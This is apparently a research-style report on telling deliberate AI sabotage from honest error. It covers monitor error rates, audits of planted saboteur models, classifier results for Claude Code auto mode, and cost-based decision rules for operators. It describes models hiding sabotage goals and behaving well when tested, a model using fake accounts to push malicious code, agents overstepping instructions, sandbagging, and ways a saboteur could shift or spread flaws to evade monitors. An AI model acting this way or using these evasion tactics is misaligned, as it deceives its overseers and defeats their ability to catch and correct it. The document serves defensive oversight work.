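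Noise also made detection harder here, because even the benign variants misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic had released. Treutlein and colleagues say the scores would easily have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign variants had behaved as well as the released models.

The result doesn't carry over to a subtle saboteur, because subtle sabotage leaves a different kind of evidence. When the team had a model look for sabotage that no mistake could explain, it never found any in the benign variants, so an auditor who finds one such transcript has nearly conclusive evidence. When the same model looked for subtler flaws that might indicate sabotage, it found some in the benign variants too. A single flaw therefore proves little, and the auditor has to compare flaw rates, as with the coding agent whose rate rose from 2% to 3%.

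That comparison needed about 2,100 tasks, roughly the number of transcripts in the audit, to produce 100-to-1 evidence. But it also required comparable tasks and a known rate of flaws in honest work, whereas an audit deliberately uses varied and adversarial situations. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated agents compare rates effectively with the tools they have.

The saboteurs were also unusually open. One wrote about its hidden goal in reasoning that the auditor could read, where it also considered whether the situation was a test and whether to behave well to earn more autonomy. A model that behaved well for the same reason, but didn't write that reason down, might have passed the audit.

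Anthropic's *AuditBench* removes some of this help. It consists of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors and were trained not to confess to it. Better tools do not always help an auditing agent with such models. The agent may underuse a tool, fail to separate signal from noise, or gather the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion.

### Who decides what counts as sabotage

In all these tests, the designers knew which cases were sabotage because they had created them. Labels are much harder to get for behavior that nobody planted.

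In 2025, one team built a classifier, using Claude Sonnet 4, to flag transcripts in which a model knowingly broke its developer's rules. The team ran it on about 3,000 transcripts meant to resemble ordinary use and reviewed 25 of those it rated most suspicious. They judged six to be knowing violations and five to be false alarms, and could not decide about the other 14. So between 24% and 80% of the 25 were correct alarms, depending on how many of the undecided cases are counted as knowing violations.

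More careful reading would not have settled every case, because a transcript may not show the agent's motive. Suppose an agent leaves a security hole in some code and writes in its notes that this is an opportunity to escape. That remark makes the case clear, but the same code without it could be an honest mistake. Experiments that vary the agent's circumstances might show whether the flaw was deliberate, but they are too slow to run on thousands of transcripts.

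A classifier of intent is hard to stress-test because a tester looking for deliberate sabotage that the classifier misses tends to end up with cases that human judges can't label either. The team considered accepting only cases that ten experts unanimously call deliberate, which would give clean labels but only for the obvious cases.

Labels for harm are more reliable than labels for intent. A tester can check in a simulation whether an agent sent a secret file to an outside server, whatever its reasons. Such tests can measure how often a monitor misses that harm, but they don't show whether the monitor can tell sabotage from accident.

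Planted cases may also differ from natural ones. At a stricter threshold that flagged only 0.1% of ordinary transcripts, the 2025 classifier caught between 0% and 85% of the team's synthetic misconduct, depending on the kind. It caught only 7% of a set of real cases in which models had gamed their tests. The team also noticed that a model instructed to misbehave tends to write as if it were helping the user, since following the instructions does help the user. A real saboteur would have no reason to write that way, so a monitor that learned to spot this tone would do better on planted cases than on real ones.

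Evaluators plant sabotage to test monitors because natural cases are scarce. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) found that Google's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs, in many cases because they were overeager. Sabotage fell close to zero when the researchers made the simulations more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave.

Test results also depend on how strong the planted attacks are. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that one monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. A low miss rate is therefore weak evidence that a monitor works unless the test attacks were at least as good as those it will face. Tests can also make monitors look worse than they would be in use. The people who planted flaws in the nine codebases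 could rerun experiments until a flaw changed the result, but an agent under constant monitoring would probably attract attention by doing that.

### Error rates from monitors in use

Published error rates from working monitors are rare. The most detailed come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It used to ask its user for permission before most commands that could change something, and users approved nearly all of them. In "auto mode", a classifier reviews the riskier actions instead and blocks those that look dangerous or that the user hasn't authorized. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these results:

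| Test set | Number of actions | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| Real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions | 52 | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The miss rate on real cases is three times the rate on synthetic ones, though the two sets also contain different kinds of harm. The real-case rate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 8% to 30%, because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

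None of these figures measures how often sabotage goes undetected. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch overreach and honest mistakes, because it had real examples of those, and wrote that it did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice. The classifier also doesn't assess intent, since it blocks dangerous actions whatever the reason.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. During a coding study, 1,053 paid testers each received one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anyone who counts on people to review thousands of alarms should expect a similar decline. (The testers were not working on their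 own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user.)

The same experiment shows that a second reviewer may add little. The classifier missed only six of the 143 commands that the testers refused, so together they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers were also more likely to miss the commands that the classifier missed. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it let through.

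Anthropic also had Apollo Research attack the classifier and strengthened it in response, which cut the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. Part of the improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the classifier had not merely learned the examples. Anthropic cautions against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

Outsiders checking how a company guards against misbehavior in its own AI systems depend on what the company shows them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

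Error rates also go out of date as the monitored models change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports tests at AISI indicating that many of the properties that let monitors catch frontier models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

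## What to do when the test cannot decide

An operator who can't tell sabotage from error still has to respond to the next alarm. A good monitor can support a limited guarantee that an alarm will probably go off before the agent does more than a stated amount of harm. This limits the damage from a confused agent as well as a malicious one. It doesn't establish the agent's intent, and no count of flaws can guarantee that an agent is honest.

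### When acting pays

An operator should act when

p × L > C

where p is the probability of sabotage, L is the loss that acting would avert if it is sabotage, and C is the cost of acting. In the earlier example of a million actions, nine of about 10,000 alarms were real, so p is about 0.0009. A $50 review of every alarm then pays for itself if it averts a loss of more than about $56,000 per real case.

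L is usually smaller than the damage sabotage could do. If reviewers recognize only half of the sabotage they look at, the damage has to exceed about $111,000 for the reviews to pay for themselves. But reviewers also find honest mistakes. If one review in 50 finds a mistake that would have cost $1,000, each review saves an average of $20 apart from any sabotage it catches, and the break-even value of L falls to about $33,000.

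The same evidence can justify one response and not another. In the first example of a bug in monitoring code, the operator ended up with a 10% probability of sabotage. Suppose the possible responses have these costs and benefits:

| Response | Cost | Loss averted if it is sabotage | Probability of sabotage needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Have a person read the change | $50 | $500,000 | 0.01% |
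| Have someone else rewrite the code | $2,000 | $1 million | 0.2% |
| Suspend the agent for a month | $300,000 | $2 million | 15% |
| Retire the agent and recheck its past work | $3 million | $10 million | 30% |

At a probability of 10%, the operator should have the code read and rewritten but keep the agent running. A second such bug soon afterward would raise the probability to about 55%, which is high enough to justify all four responses.

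The 10% depends on the operator's initial guess that 1% of such agents are subverted. A colleague who started at 0.1% would reach only 1.1%, but would still agree to the first two responses. People who disagree about how likely sabotage is can often agree on responses that take little effort.

### Cheap checks before costly ones

An operator can save most of the review budget by running a cheap check before the $50 review. Suppose the second monitor from the earlier example, which left about eight real alarms and 100 false ones, is an automated check that costs $1 per alarm. If reviewers see only the remaining alarms, the total cost falls from about $500,000 to about $15,400, or about $1,900 for each real case that reaches a reviewer.

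The two-stage process misses about one more case. To find it, reviewers would have to read the 9,900 alarms that the cheap check cleared, at a cost of about $550,000 per real case. The two-stage process is therefore better if a case of sabotage costs between $1,900 and $550,000. Above that, the operator should review every alarm. The saving shrinks if the cheap check makes the same errors as the monitor. If the check cleared only 90% of the false alarms instead of 99%, the cost per real case would be about $7,500.

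Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched its own records in two stages after Claude models had gained access to outside systems. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

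The search found all four known incidents, but this is a weak test because there were only four. Its detection rate could still be as low as 47% (one-sided 95% bound). An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. A better reviewer would not have caught the incident, because the reviewer never received those transcripts.

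### Harm that accumulates and harm done in one act

For harm that builds up gradually, the operator can calculate the expected damage before an alarm. If each flaw costs $1,000, the coding agent with a 3% flaw rate does about $21,000 of damage before the evidence reaches 100 to 1, and the agent with a 2.1% rate does about $183,000.

The monitor needs to keep only a running score, but the operator needs the full records to repair the damage. The agent with a 2.1% flaw rate has completed about 183,000 tasks and produced about 3,800 serious flaws by the time the evidence against it is strong. Only 183 of those flaws are deliberate, and nobody knows which ones. At 1,000 tasks a day, reaching that point takes six months, so a company that deletes its logs after 30 days will have lost most of the records it needs.

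Capping the number of tasks an agent does limits the harm that monitoring cannot detect. With a baseline of 10,000 honest tasks, an agent can add about three flaws per 1,000 tasks and stay within the margin of error, which loses the operator about $3 per task. An operator willing to risk $100,000 should therefore stop to check after about 33,000 tasks. The check must add new evidence, such as a larger baseline or a close inspection of old work, because only restarting the count would let the agent cause another $100,000 of undetected loss.

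Some caps don't require statistics. If a billing agent can approve at most 500 refunds a day, each up to $200, it can't give away more than $100,000 a day in refunds, whatever its motives.

None of this helps if a single act can do the damage. Suppose a monitor has a 90% chance of catching each harmful act, independently of the others. A saboteur that must succeed three times has a 0.1% chance of going unnoticed, but one that needs a single success has a 10% chance. Even if the monitor catches the act, an alarm is of little use once the customer database has been deleted.

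For such acts, prevention has to come first. The simplest measure is to withhold access that the job doesn't require, which causes no false alarms. The operator can also hold the dangerous actions that remain possible until a check clears them. Holding every action would be slow, but if only 20,000 of the million are irreversible, a 1% false-alarm rate on those stops about 200 honest actions, which cost $10,000 to review. The operator could accept a 10% false-alarm rate on irreversible actions to catch more sabotage, which would raise the review cost to $100,000.

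Operators can also make some irreversible acts reversible, for example by backing up files and adding a waiting period to payments. A software change that first goes to 1% of users can still do harm, but someone has time to notice and withdraw it. Operators cannot take back a leaked secret, so secrets need the strictest limits on access.

### Responses that work whatever the cause

The decision rule above counts only the benefit if the agent is a saboteur. A fuller version also counts the benefit if it made a mistake:

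expected benefit = p × (benefit if sabotage) + (1 − p) × (benefit if mistake)

If the two benefits are equal, p cancels out, and the operator can act without knowing the cause. Restoring broken monitoring code is worth as much if the agent broke it by accident as if it did so on purpose. Other responses work for only one of the causes:

| Response | If the agent made a mistake | If the agent meant it |
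| --- | --- | --- |
| Restore the code and repair the damage | Works | Works |
| Remove access the job doesn't need | Prevents a repeat | Prevents a repeat by the same means |
| Clarify the instructions | May remove the cause | Leaves the motive in place |
| Ask the agent to find similar bugs | Probably finds some | Lets it choose which to report |
| Retire the agent | Loses a useful worker | Removes the saboteur |

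Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents to both a failure of operational security and the models' alignment. Closing the accidental internet connection was right whatever the models' reasons for acting. But it would not have prevented a separate incident at AISI, where testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions online. Preventing that takes either tighter limits on what the model can do online or a change to the model, and the right change to the model depends on why it acted.

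### Can operators ignore intent?

Companies have good reason to ignore intent most of the time. A data leak harms customers just as much when it is accidental. Tests, backups and limits on access reduce the harm from both deliberate subversion and error. A company can check whether these measures work, whereas even careful reviewers often can't agree on what an agent intended. Security engineers already limit what an employee's account can reach without first deciding whether the employee is honest.

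In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that AI safety researchers have largely treated the incidents of 2026 as a crisis for alignment. The paper looks for a middle ground between that view and that of cybersecurity specialists.

The main objection is that a saboteur can adapt to a fix that would cure a mistake. Suppose that in 10,000 tasks an honest agent produces 10 flaws in oversight code and 190 elsewhere, and a saboteur produces the same flaws plus 100 more in oversight code. The operator then installs a check that catches every flaw in oversight code. The honest agent still produces 190 flaws elsewhere, but the saboteur may move its extra 100 there, for a total of 290. Oversight code would look perfect in both cases, but the count elsewhere would reveal the difference, because 290 is about seven standard deviations above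 190. A more careful saboteur might spread the flaws over a longer period or switch to a harm that nobody counts, so the operator should keep the other limits in place after a fix appears to work.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Claude Mythos 5 behaved better because of better training or only because they were aware of being tested. Both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during AISI's test, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

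Intent also matters when the best response to sabotage is too expensive to use on a mistake. Suppose an operator can rewrite an agent's instructions for $5,000 or replace the agent for $100,000. Either would prevent future flaws costing $40,000 if the agent is confused, but only replacement would prevent a $1 million loss if it is a saboteur. Replacement is better if the probability of sabotage is above 9.5%.

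At a probability of 10%, the choice is close, and an investigation that settled the question for certain would be worth up to about $85,000. At 0.1%, it would be worth only about $900, because the operator would almost always rewrite the instructions anyway. Real investigations are worth less because they leave some uncertainty. Operators should investigate only when the answer could change an expensive decision, and otherwise just repair the damage.

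### Five questions for a safety claim

A developer that says its monitoring keeps risk low is making a claim about all these quantities, whether or not it states them. Someone judging the claim can ask five questions. For the coding agent, good answers might look like this:

| Question | Example of an answer |
| --- | --- |
| Which baseline? | 200 serious flaws in 10,000 tasks by a trusted source, so an honest rate of at most about 2.3% |
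| Which adversary? | One that plants flaws at a steady rate and can't falsify the records |
| What detectable excess? | A rise in the flaw rate from 2% to 3% |
| Over how many actions? | About 4,600 tasks on average for 100-to-1 evidence |
| What harm before the alarm? | About 46 planted flaws, or $46,000 if no flaw costs more than $1,000 |

A critic can challenge each answer separately, for example by arguing that the baseline might come from easier work or that one flaw might cost far more than $1,000. The critic would have nothing specific to test in a claim that "our monitors make sabotage unlikely."

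Developers sometimes state a limit on what they can detect. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for predicting a model's behavior by simulating its deployment. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026) reports that the method used about 1.3 million conversations and had a detection floor of roughly one in 200,000 messages, so it could miss rarer behaviors. In a service that handles 100 million messages a day, a behavior at that floor would occur about 500 times a day.

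Such figures are unusual. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR, thinks outside evaluators should for now focus more on producing and publishing concrete evidence than on auditing claims.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

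Anthropic has published some of the most detailed arguments of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

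*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, explains the argument. It covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model, and it divides naturally arising misalignment into three kinds. For each, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and whether Anthropic would stop the harm in time:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgment | Chance of stopping the harm |
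| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Present, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to some situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

The baseline is largely Anthropic's experience with earlier models. Anthropic trained them in similar ways and saw no severe, pervasive misalignment. This supports the claim only if Anthropic would have noticed such misalignment, and the post points out that much of the argument treats a lack of evidence of misconduct as evidence that no misconduct occurred.

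The report's most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Anthropic's earlier *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview lists relevant abilities such as reasoning opaquely, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. The report therefore assumes an adversary much weaker than the attacker in the theorems, who knows the whole system.

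How strongly a clean monitoring record counts against sabotage depends on how likely a saboteur was to escape notice. Suppose an outsider initially gives a 5% probability that a model is a saboteur, and monitors then find nothing. If a saboteur had only a 5% chance of escaping notice, the probability falls to about 0.3%. If that chance was 80%, it falls only to about 4%.

The detection argument for reversible harm has four steps. A misaligned model would probably try more than once, many of the attempts would occur where Anthropic has monitoring, the monitors would catch at least one, and Anthropic would then stop the harm. If each step had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold 66% of the time.

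Some of Anthropic's disclosures show how the second step can fail. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks that it had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is. That classifier guards against a different danger, but the gap shows why a reader should ask how many actions a monitor examined, because a period without alarms is not evidence of good behavior if the monitor wasn't running.

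Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) usefully makes separate arguments about reversible threats, irreversible threats and "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model holds back effort across a lot of safety research. It also distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action, such as isolated environments and reviews of code changes. The first step of the chain, repeated attempts, would not protect against a single irreversible act, so that case needs its own argument.

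Sandbagging is the hardest of these cases to judge with the five questions. The harm accumulates, so a long record should help, but nobody knows how good the research would have been if the model had tried its best, so there is no baseline for measuring an excess. Anthropic responds that sandbagging alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that the company might still catch it, although the LessWrong post notes that the report admits sandbagging is inherently hard to detect.

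### Why METR agreed, and for how long

In their October 2026 review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues said their best guess was that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

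An operator can therefore learn little from the agreement on "low" about whether the monitors work. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan poses little catastrophic risk even if the monitoring is poor. It could still do ordinary damage, such as planting flaws that cost $1,000 each, which a rating of catastrophic risk doesn't cover.

METR (2026) had already expressed doubts about detection in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is good evidence against frequent, visible harm but weak evidence against a rare act that a model saves for an important occasion. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive its alignment tests were, since the model's awareness of being tested may have made them less sensitive.

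A claim that depends on models' limited capability stops being valid as they improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. On the separate danger from automated research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

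A developer that relies on its models' limited capability should therefore name the abilities that would invalidate its claim and test for them before each new model gets access to important systems. If the models gain those abilities, the developer has to show that its monitoring and restrictions would still work. In October, METR was not confident that they would.

Outsiders may find that hard to judge. METR could publish its main conclusions about the pace of research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Even researchers at the two organizations, who had access to it, remained unsure how to interpret much of it.
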